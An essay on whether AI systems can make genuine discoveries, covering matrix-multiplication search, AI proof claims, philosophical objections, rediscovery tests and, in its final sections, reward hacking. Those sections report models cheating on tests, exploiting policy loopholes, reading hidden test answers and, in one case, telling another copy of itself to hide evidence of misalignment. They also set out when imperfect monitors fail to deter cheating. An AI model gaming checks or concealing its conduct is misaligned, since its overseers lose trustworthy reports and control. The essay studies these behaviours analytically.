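A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The school method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by first adding and subtracting some of the entries. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, and using his method both on the blocks and within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For half a century, nobody found a general method that needed fewer multiplications and also worked on blocks.

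DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search into a game for one player, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues describe in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a piece that corresponds to one multiplication, and the aim is to reduce the table to zeros in as few moves as possible. There are usually more than a trillion possible moves. AlphaTensor used a search based on AlphaZero's and learned from its own games and from artificial examples made by adding random pieces together.

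AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but it works only in an arithmetic that has just the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not get below 49.

AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, used human knowledge again. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic checker scores the result, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, and that program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Other researchers soon derived a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

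Anyone can confirm such a method by multiplying out the algebra, so there is little doubt that it works. It is less clear that a human assumption had hidden it. Strassen's method made 49 multiplications the natural target, but people had already used computers to look for a lower count. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a different search to reduce its count for 5 × 5 matrices in the 0-and-1 arithmetic from 96 to 95. These are better examples of a search space too large for unaided people than of a mental block. AlphaEvolve's success is also evidence that a system need not avoid human knowledge to surpass human results, though it benefited from three more years of progress in AI than AlphaTensor did.

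### How often do models succeed?

Failed attempts mostly go unreported, so successes like these don't show how often machines succeed. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI measured a success rate using FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems. The best model solved two of them, or about 3%, within a fixed budget.

That figure probably understates what models have achieved on Erdős's problems as a whole, because a set of open problems excludes those that models had already solved. A larger budget might also produce more solutions. But even at a 3% success rate, a list of 500 similar problems would give about 15 solutions. Litt observes in Alon and colleagues' paper that the best unaided AI mathematics has come from going through entire lists and solving some of the problems, whereas a human mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

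Wood warns in the same paper that a celebrated proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The failures also take up the time of the people who check them, since a wrong proof can take as long to read as a right one.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down.

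According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems and expected to solve none. OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours. It published a written proof and a Lean version.

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but could learn little from it. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked Lean version does not correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The computer check therefore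 supports the claim that a proof exists, but does not verify the written one.

The proof also relies on a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid towards breakdown. Two of the Clay institute's four versions of the problem allow such a force, and OpenAI says it settled those two. But Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that the force is controversial, because many mathematicians care most about whether a fluid can break down without one.

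On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have proved that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had reported confirming the proof. Neither Navier–Stokes claim had received official recognition by late November.

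Experts were already paying close attention to this problem. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related questions for nearly a year, with help from AI. OpenAI's system may have found an approach that nobody had considered, but until mathematicians understand the proof, they can't say which human assumption, if any, it avoided.

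### 722 manuscripts and a missing workforce

On 6 October, OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many come with Lean proofs, but the company says the results without them could contain errors, so not all 722 are confirmed discoveries. Even when there is a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript, and the Navier–Stokes paper had problems on this point.

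Three weeks later, the company announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, so if the disproof holds up, it would resemble the unit distance case. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start interpreting it.

The same day, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written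 proof, which OpenAI had not released.

The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says that Balaban's approach had no obvious flaw but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. In this case, people already knew of a promising approach, but too few were willing or able to complete the work.

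## Are these solutions new, or new combinations of old ideas?

The proof about primitive sets combined familiar methods that nobody had used together on that problem. A sceptic could accept that machines have solved problems experts couldn't, and still say the solutions only rearrange what people already know.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made this objection easier to test by distinguishing ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A child who notices that two odd numbers always add up to an even one has discovered something new to her, although countless people noticed it before. Champion notes in *Strong Novelty Regained* that an idea new to history must also be new to whoever has it first. A system that could only repeat what it had read would therefore never produce an idea new to history.

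Boden also described three types of creativity, which Duede summarises in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*. *Combinational* creativity joins existing ideas, as the primitive sets proof did. *Exploratory* creativity extends an existing framework. Move 37 is an example, since AlphaGo found a possibility within the rules of Go that people had neglected.

*Transformational* creativity changes the framework itself, so that ideas that once made no sense become possible. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. There is no undisputed example from a machine. One candidate is a new approach to quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted in November 2026 after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s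 *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Chandrasekaran claims the approach gives finite answers for calculations that normally give infinities. But one physicist pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the critic Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the approach works, it would be hard to separate the model's contribution from Chandrasekaran's.

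A solution's type also depends on how we describe the framework. If the framework for the unit distance problem is "pick one number field and enlarge the grid", OpenAI's model changed it by using an endless sequence of fields. If the framework is algebraic number theory, the model only explored it.

Duede separates creative results from creative ways of reaching them. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, you can notice that they form 50 pairs that each make 101, while a computer can add them one by one. Both methods give 5,050, but most philosophers would not call the second creative, because it is brute force. The distinction doesn't matter if you want to know what machines will find, since an overlooked solution is just as surprising when it comes from brute force. The sceptical arguments below matter more because, if they are right, some results are out of reach for machines.

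### Can a program find a use that nobody listed?

An engine block is meant to power a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles, or something to crack a coconut on. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use this example to argue that computers can never have general intelligence. Their argument is roughly:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
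2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance or deduce one use from another.
3. A program can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its design already defines, openly or implicitly.
4. So no program can find a truly new use, and no program can have general intelligence.

The second premise is plausible, but a program can produce an answer without having a list of answers. A language model can write any English sentence, including one that describes a use nobody has thought of for an engine block. This is an objection to the third premise. Roli and colleagues would answer that the sentence was only a combination that was possible in the program from the start. They compare a program to a box of LEGO, which can make a huge number of models, but only ones that fit the way the bricks connect. A person with sticky tape and a cutter can make models outside those limits.

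However, if everything a program could ever output counts as already defined, the third premise becomes true by definition and no longer rules out the possibility that a program could find a use that is new to everyone else.

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is also hard to reconcile with the premise, because it relied on physical effects that nobody had written into his search program. Those effects came from the chip on which Thompson tested each design.

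Roli and colleagues do consider a machine that acts in the physical world, a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. The robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this matters or whether it was getting closer to its goal. They conclude that success would be blind luck. That is a fair description of a robot with no useful prior knowledge, but it shows only that success is unlikely, not that it is impossible.

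They also concede that a program could work out the coconut trick if it had three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners; such corners break breakable things; and coconuts are breakable. They assumed someone would have to program these in. Language models learn many such facts from text, without anyone deciding in advance what the facts will be useful for.

Champion makes a related reply to philosophers who think a learning system can't change scientific concepts if its designers used the existing ones to build it. Suppose researchers train a program to predict where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. They have to use an old concept to label each place as having had an aftershock or not. But those labels don't settle how the main shock and the aftershocks are related, which is the interesting question.

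Roli and colleagues also argue that a program can't want anything, so nothing is relevant to it. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops this argument by contrasting programs with living things, which make and maintain themselves and can therefore set their own goals. One participant in an online discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects to the related claim that a program's actions don't come from its own history, arguing that a language model's weights are a record of its training. Whether a machine can want things mainly affects which problems it would choose. The coconut robot already has a goal, and the argument doesn't explain why a goal set by someone else would be harder to reach.

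### Can learning from the past contradict the past?

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make a different argument, based on how systems learn. In outline:

1. A system that learns from data believes things only as far as the data support them.
2. Important new ideas often begin as beliefs that the available data seem to contradict.
3. People can pursue such a belief by forming a theory of causes and running experiments to produce new data, but a system that learns from past data can't.
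4. So such a system can't originate these ideas.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds, that the heaviest flying birds struggle to take off, and that ostriches and emus don't fly at all. He concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur Wright described his belief in flight as an affliction. Felin and Holweg say that anyone who had followed the evidence would have given up on flight.

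They also imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633. Nearly all of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would call Galileo deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the respected astronomer Tycho Brahe.

The flight example supports the second premise less than it seems to. LeConte's birds fit the rule "heavy things can't fly", but they also fit "muscles can't lift heavy things", which doesn't rule out flight with an engine. The Wrights contradicted expert opinion about the data more than the data themselves. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell such a belief from a delusion in advance. Presumably many more people held beliefs just as stubbornly as Wilbur Wright and were wrong.

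Recent results that contradict expert belief are evidence that the conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise. A solver can try an idea without believing it. If an attempt costs $1 and success is worth $100, an idea with a 5% chance of working is worth trying, because the average return is $5. OpenAI's model looked for a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture even though most experts believed there was none. A machine that can test an unlikely idea overnight doesn't need the kind of conviction Wilbur Wright had, which a person may need to spend years on one.

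A result from physics is less clear. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger and his collaborators worked with ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. They studied an amplitude, a quantity used to calculate the probability of an interaction. Physicists had sometimes presumed that amplitudes of this kind could not exist. Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with "a creative person". But he had been stuck on a conjecture before he turned to the models, so people had apparently questioned the presumption first.

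The third premise applies to a model that can only answer from memory, but researchers can also connect models to equipment. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an experiment at Yale University in which Anthropic's Claude controls the shape of laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the results. Claude can do in one night what would take a person a week. It is producing new data, although people built the experiment and decided what Claude could vary. Felin and Holweg limit their claims to AI as it was when they wrote, and allow that later systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

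Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about Einstein. Learning systems usually improve by reducing their prediction errors, and Newton's theory of gravity had very few. The main exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing another planet, Vulcan. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy thinks a machine would have done the same. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but does not accept that it could come up with those assumptions.

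Human astronomers proposed Vulcan, so this example doesn't show a difference between people and machines. Besides Mercury, Einstein was also working on a conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity, which he had published in 1905. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A system that only reduced prediction errors would have missed this conflict, but one that checked accepted theories against each other could have found it.

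### Do models question the problem they are given?

The van der Schaar Lab, a machine learning group at the University of Cambridge, makes a more cautious argument. van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* accepts that models can combine ideas and explore solutions in depth, but holds that they struggle to revise the problem itself. Its reasoning, which draws on how developers train models, amounts to this:

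1. Transformational creativity means changing how a problem is framed.
2. Training rewards models for doing well on problems that someone else has framed.
3. Such training doesn't by itself teach a model to change the framing.
4. So transformational creativity doesn't emerge naturally, although new methods might add it.

The third premise is only partly right. A new framing is sometimes the best way to solve the original problem, as counting colours is for the dominoes on the cut chessboard. If a model counts colours and gets the right answer, an automatic checker rewards it as it would any other right answer. But a checker built around a poor question can't reward the model for replacing that question with a better one. The argument is therefore more convincing about choosing questions than about solving them. Even so, trained models in the OMEGA experiments usually failed when solving a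 problem needed an unfamiliar strategy.

Physics provides some evidence of the same divide. The Russian report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test with 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for less than $3 each on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Physicists at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. However, the problems required known methods, and someone had already chosen the questions. The one problem that no model solved was ambiguously worded and required finding the differential equation behind a given curve.

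John Sous of Yale told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He thinks interesting physics starts earlier, when people encounter something confusing and build a model to explain it. He says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can do research from beginning to end.

### Is recombination a lesser kind of discovery?

Much human discovery is recombination too. The Wright brothers put an engine and propellers on wings that owed much to earlier gliders. Einstein described gravity with a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, and his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it. These examples challenge the assumption that a combination of things already defined can't be truly new, which Roli and colleagues need to get from their third premise to their conclusion.

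Whether something counts as a new combination of old parts depends on how small the parts are. Every scientific theory is one if the parts are letters, but hardly any important discovery is one if the parts are whole theories. Someone who says that machines "only recombine" therefore has to say which parts machines recombine and show that people do something else.

Einstein's use of Riemann's geometry shows that recombining old ideas can produce major discoveries, but it doesn't show that machines can produce every combination people can. Riemann's work became relevant only after Einstein saw that gravity might be a matter of geometry.

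### Ten solutions that were already in print

A model can also appear to discover something that it has only looked up. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted the post.

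In Boden's terms, these solutions were not new to history, and GPT-5 had not worked them out for itself. Finding them was still useful, because a paper that solves a problem may not mention Erdős or use the same words as his question. This is evidence that GPT-5 searched the literature well, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problems.

Bloom could easily identify the mistake because GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. Retrieval is much harder to recognise when a model reproduces a proof from its training data as if it were working from scratch. A proof checker can't detect this, since a copied proof is as valid as an original one. Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't rule out retrieval either. In the test with 50 physics problems, this hardly changed the models' scores, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the models had already absorbed much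 of the literature.

The unit distance result is hard to explain as retrieval, because specialists knew the literature well and most believed the opposite. The model must have recalled many of the ideas it used, such as Golod and Shafarevich's construction, but a mathematician would have done so too.

### Hiding the answer

To test whether a model can rediscover something, researchers have to make sure that it doesn't already contain the answer. One method is to make a trained model unlearn it. *ИИ не смог заново открыть почти половину базовых алгоритмов информатики* (2026), another Russian report, describes a study called *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* The researchers adjusted three open models to suppress information about 20 basic algorithms, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. They then gave the models programming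 problems that called for those algorithms. The models could write code, run it and correct their mistakes.

Without hints, the three models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms between them. Simple or intuitive algorithms were easier to recover than ones that depend on a less obvious idea. General hints helped the models recover some of the others, and step-by-step hints sometimes made a model better than it had been before forgetting the algorithm. Feedback from a separate checking program kept the models from giving up early but didn't help them recover any more algorithms.

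In another experiment, the researchers left the models' knowledge intact but stopped them from writing words connected with the algorithm's name. Success fell by 19–39%, which suggests the models were partly using the name to recall a solution.

The researchers treat their results as a rough upper limit on what these models can reinvent, because the models may retain some of the suppressed knowledge. But suppressing one algorithm could damage related skills that a person would use to reinvent it, which would make the models look worse than they are.

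Researchers can also disguise the question so that a model can't simply match the wording to a known answer. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do this by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms. A capable model may still recognise the puzzle, much as a physicist would recognise relativity in a story about lifts and falling people.

ARIA (2026), the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a test in which models have to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. Because the worlds are newly invented, models can't have learned their rules from training data, but information can still leak in other ways. In early runs, agents could sometimes see old logs or shared folders, and some tried to read about previous attempts instead of running new experiments. Invented worlds may also be easier to understand than nature,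 because somebody was able to think of their rules and program them.

### A language model from 1930

The most direct test is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover scientific breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

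In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they suggested testing whether such models can come up with later inventions, including a helicopter patented in 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 description of a universal computing machine, and the photocopying process patented in 1942. They did not report that the model had reinvented any of these.

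In a simpler test, they showed models trained on old text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, giving each model 100 tries per problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, but their results improved slowly with model size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best one, the model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Though far simpler than inventing the computer, this was new to the model and suggests that it had grasped the idea of undoing an operation.

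Levine and colleagues also admit that later knowledge leaked into the training text, because some modern documents carry the wrong date and old books can have modern introductions. Although the researchers filtered the text, the model still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used Claude models to help train the chat version, and this could have introduced more modern ideas. A few leaked pages about modern history are unlikely to teach a model Python, so the leak matters less for the programming test than it would for a discovery from the 1930s.

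We could not conclude much from a failure yet, because talkie is a weak model. It learned from 260 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a word), about a fiftieth of the 13 trillion that Felin and Holweg give for leading models in early 2024. Much of its text also contains scanning errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. General relativity poses another obstacle because much of the physics that Einstein relied on was in German.

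A success would be convincing only if the researchers had also avoided giving the answer away. They could measure their hints in bits, as Timothy Gowers suggests. Suppose the question steers the model towards one of 32 equally promising directions, a hint of 5 bits. The model then writes 1,000 theories, and a physicist who knows the answer picks out the right one, which adds about 10 more. Together, these hints are equivalent to picking one idea out of roughly 32,000. To avoid this, the researchers could fix the questions in advance, have the model choose its own best theory, and include some questions whose obvious historical answer turned out to be wrong. They could also train versions with earlier cut-off dates. If a version whose training data stops decades before the necessary groundwork does just as well, leaked knowledge is the likely reason.

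Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing current models on a discovery published after their training data was collected. This avoids the weakness of models trained only on old text. Artiles and colleagues similarly tested their method on papers from 2025. But researchers often discuss a discovery in talks and drafts for months before they publish it, so the training data may already contain parts of the answer. Each discovery also works as a test only until developers train new models on text that describes it.

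## Do machines exploit loopholes because they do not know the unwritten rules?

Learning systems sometimes score well by exploiting a loophole in a way their designers don't want, which is called reward hacking. Schneier blamed this on machines not knowing people's norms, but a system could also know a norm and break it anyway.

Suppose a company pays a new employee for every complaint he closes, and he closes them all without reading them. He may not realise that the company wants its customers helped. If someone asks whether his manager would approve, he will say yes or be unsure, and he will probably stop once somebody explains. Or he may know what the company wants but care more about the money. In that case he will say no, if he is honest, and explaining what the company wants won't help, though checking his work might.

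A machine is *ignorant* of an unwritten rule if nothing in it represents the rule, so the rule can't affect what it does. It is *indifferent* if it represents the rule but the rule has little influence on its actions. An ignorant system should do no better than chance when asked whether its designers would approve of a loophole. An indifferent system should be able to predict that they would object, and use the loophole anyway. It might also lie about whether they would approve, so the answer "no, they wouldn't approve" is more informative than "yes".

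### Programs with no concept of a rule

The programs in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) clearly exploited loopholes because they had no information about the unwritten rules. The paper collects 32 first-hand accounts of artificial evolution surprising the people who ran it. Typically, a researcher chose the score that determined which candidates reproduced.

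In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to evolve ways of moving across land, so he rewarded their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed without any walking. Some somersaulted to keep going. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. He first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures scored well by being tall, without jumping. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that started lowest. Evolution produced a creature with a large head on a long thin pole, which scored well by tipping over and swinging its foot into the air.

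Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from getting faster at copying themselves, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. He had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they encountered those inputs. They did this without any representation of Ofria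 or what he wanted.

We can't ask programs like Sims's falling tower whether their designers would approve, but the only way to change their behaviour was to change the score, the test or the simulation. Lehman and colleagues explain that a scoring rule often leaves out things that experts know but have never had to say. One evolved lens system met all the formal requirements and performed twice as well as two earlier designs, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to forbid.

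The loophole is also often easier to find than the intended solution. Walking requires coordinating several limbs, while falling over requires only height. The evolutionary program was therefore much more likely to propose falling over than an engineer would have been. Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how often evolution exploits a badly chosen score, though they think such exploits are probably the most common way evolution surprises people.

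### Making the rules clearer

A language model is trained on many descriptions of cheating and of how people react to it, so it is much less likely to be ignorant of the rules. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a participant's one-week replication on a single task, in which o3 was supposed to train a model and not copy an existing one.

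o3 cheated in all ten runs. The participant then made the instructions clearer, stating explicitly that o3 had to train the model and couldn't copy the reference one, but this didn't help. Adding a sentence that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced the number to three runs out of ten. If the threat really had no effect, a difference that large would appear in only about three of every thousand such experiments.

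Ignorance does not easily explain these results, because o3 broke a rule that was now in its instructions. Indifference fits them better, since a system that knows a rule but gives it little weight may still respond to a penalty. However, o3 could also learn from the threat that some ways of doing the task would count as cheating. Another language model judged which runs were honest, and it could have missed subtler cheating. Ten runs on one task are also weak evidence of how often o3 cheats in general.

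### An airline's fare rules

A broken rule is easy to recognise when the instructions say "train the model" and the system copies an existing one, but it can be harder to recognise in τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which a model plays an airline employee and has to follow the company's policies. Under those policies, passengers with basic economy tickets can't change their flights, and the model is supposed to refuse if they ask.

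Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways round this. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". The other was to upgrade the passenger from basic economy, since any passenger may change cabin, and then change the flights, which the policy allows for the higher class. The model sometimes moved the passenger back down afterwards. In its reasoning, it noted that the upgrade would cost more but was "a legitimate path within the policy".

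The test marked these solutions as failures. Anthropic, the model's developer, calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and an example of creative problem solving in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, but adds that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as reward hacking. Anthropic is less approving in the technical report it published with the model, which says that the model reached "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and that this shows a gap between the letter and the spirit of its instructions.

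The airline doesn't explain in its policy why basic economy passengers can't change their flights. If it wants to sell flexibility at a higher price, it may be content for a passenger to upgrade first, since he has paid for that flexibility. If he then moves back down to basic economy, he gets the flexibility without keeping the more expensive ticket, which looks more like evasion. Cancelling and rebooking could be acceptable or evasive, depending on what the cancellation costs. If the airline wants to keep these passengers on their original flights whatever they pay, all three workarounds defeat its purpose.

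Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, considers the behaviour acceptable unless someone has told the model to follow the spirit of the rules, and says he would expect a human employee who noticed the option to do the same. When he put the case to several models, Opus found it difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. Asking a model whether its designers would approve is a poor test of whether it knows the unwritten rules when informed people and other models disagree about the answer.

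Opus 4.5 also responded to clearer instructions, unlike o3. When Anthropic changed the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the airline's intention affected the model's choice once the policy stated it. Before that, the model may have been unsure of the intention, or it may have given the customer's interests more weight. Anthropic thinks the model acted out of empathy, because its reasoning included remarks such as "This is heartbreaking" about a customer whose relative had died. Such remarks are some evidence of this, but a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its choice.

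How the test treats such solutions affects how capable the model looks. On the original airline test, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the test, the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%, respectively. The corrections also fixed other errors in the tasks and grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the change.

### How much work can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

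The same problem made it almost impossible to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

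METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

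| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

How we score cheating can change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

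We can't tell from any of these rules how often the model could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes it never could, and counting it as success assumes it always could. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors. It also warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

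METR found evidence of concealment as well as cheating. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want. An employee who doesn't know he is breaking a rule has no reason to hide it, so concealment is some evidence that the model was not ignorant of the rules.

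Ofria's organisms also hid what they were doing, and they had no concept of a rule, so hiding alone does not show that a machine knows it is breaking one. But their behaviour was a fixed response to particular inputs, and Ofria's own test had selected for it over many generations. GPT-5.6 Sol described in words what the other copy should hide, which is much harder to do without representing that somebody would object.

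Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI agents' efforts to learn how to exploit the system that graded them. However, METR relied heavily on one of the models involved to analyse the records.

### How training could produce indifference

A model learns about people's norms mostly from text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for results, and an automatic checker usually can't tell whether the model got them in the way the designers wanted. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a hard problem. Fifteen are legitimate attempts that fail, and one passes by exploiting a gap in the tests. DeepSeek's formula gives that program an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had properly solved the problem.

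Training therefore makes the exploit more likely, but it puts no particular pressure on the model to lose its knowledge that people would object. Other parts of training may reward the model for using that knowledge to answer questions about ethics. The model could then answer questions about cheating correctly and still cheat when a checker rewards the result.

Developers can add a monitor that penalises cheating, but an imperfect monitor may not be enough. Suppose honest work passes a hard task 10% of the time and earns 1 when it does. A loophole always passes, but a monitor catches it with probability *d* and then gives it −1. The average reward for using the loophole is

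(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*

This is more than the honest average of 0.1 whenever *d* is below 45%. On an easy task that honest work passes 95% of the time, the loophole has the higher average only if *d* is below 2.5%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model knows the rule. If the monitor catches some kinds of cheating more easily than others, training will also favour the kinds it misses. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

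Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems substantially increases the rate at which models exploit gaps in their instructions. They are unlikely to know less about people's wishes afterwards, so the increase is better evidence for indifference than for ignorance. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small artificial worlds that researchers had built to study the safety of reinforcement learning programs. It concludes that reward hacking follows from having capable models optimise an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and doesn't depend on particular training choices.

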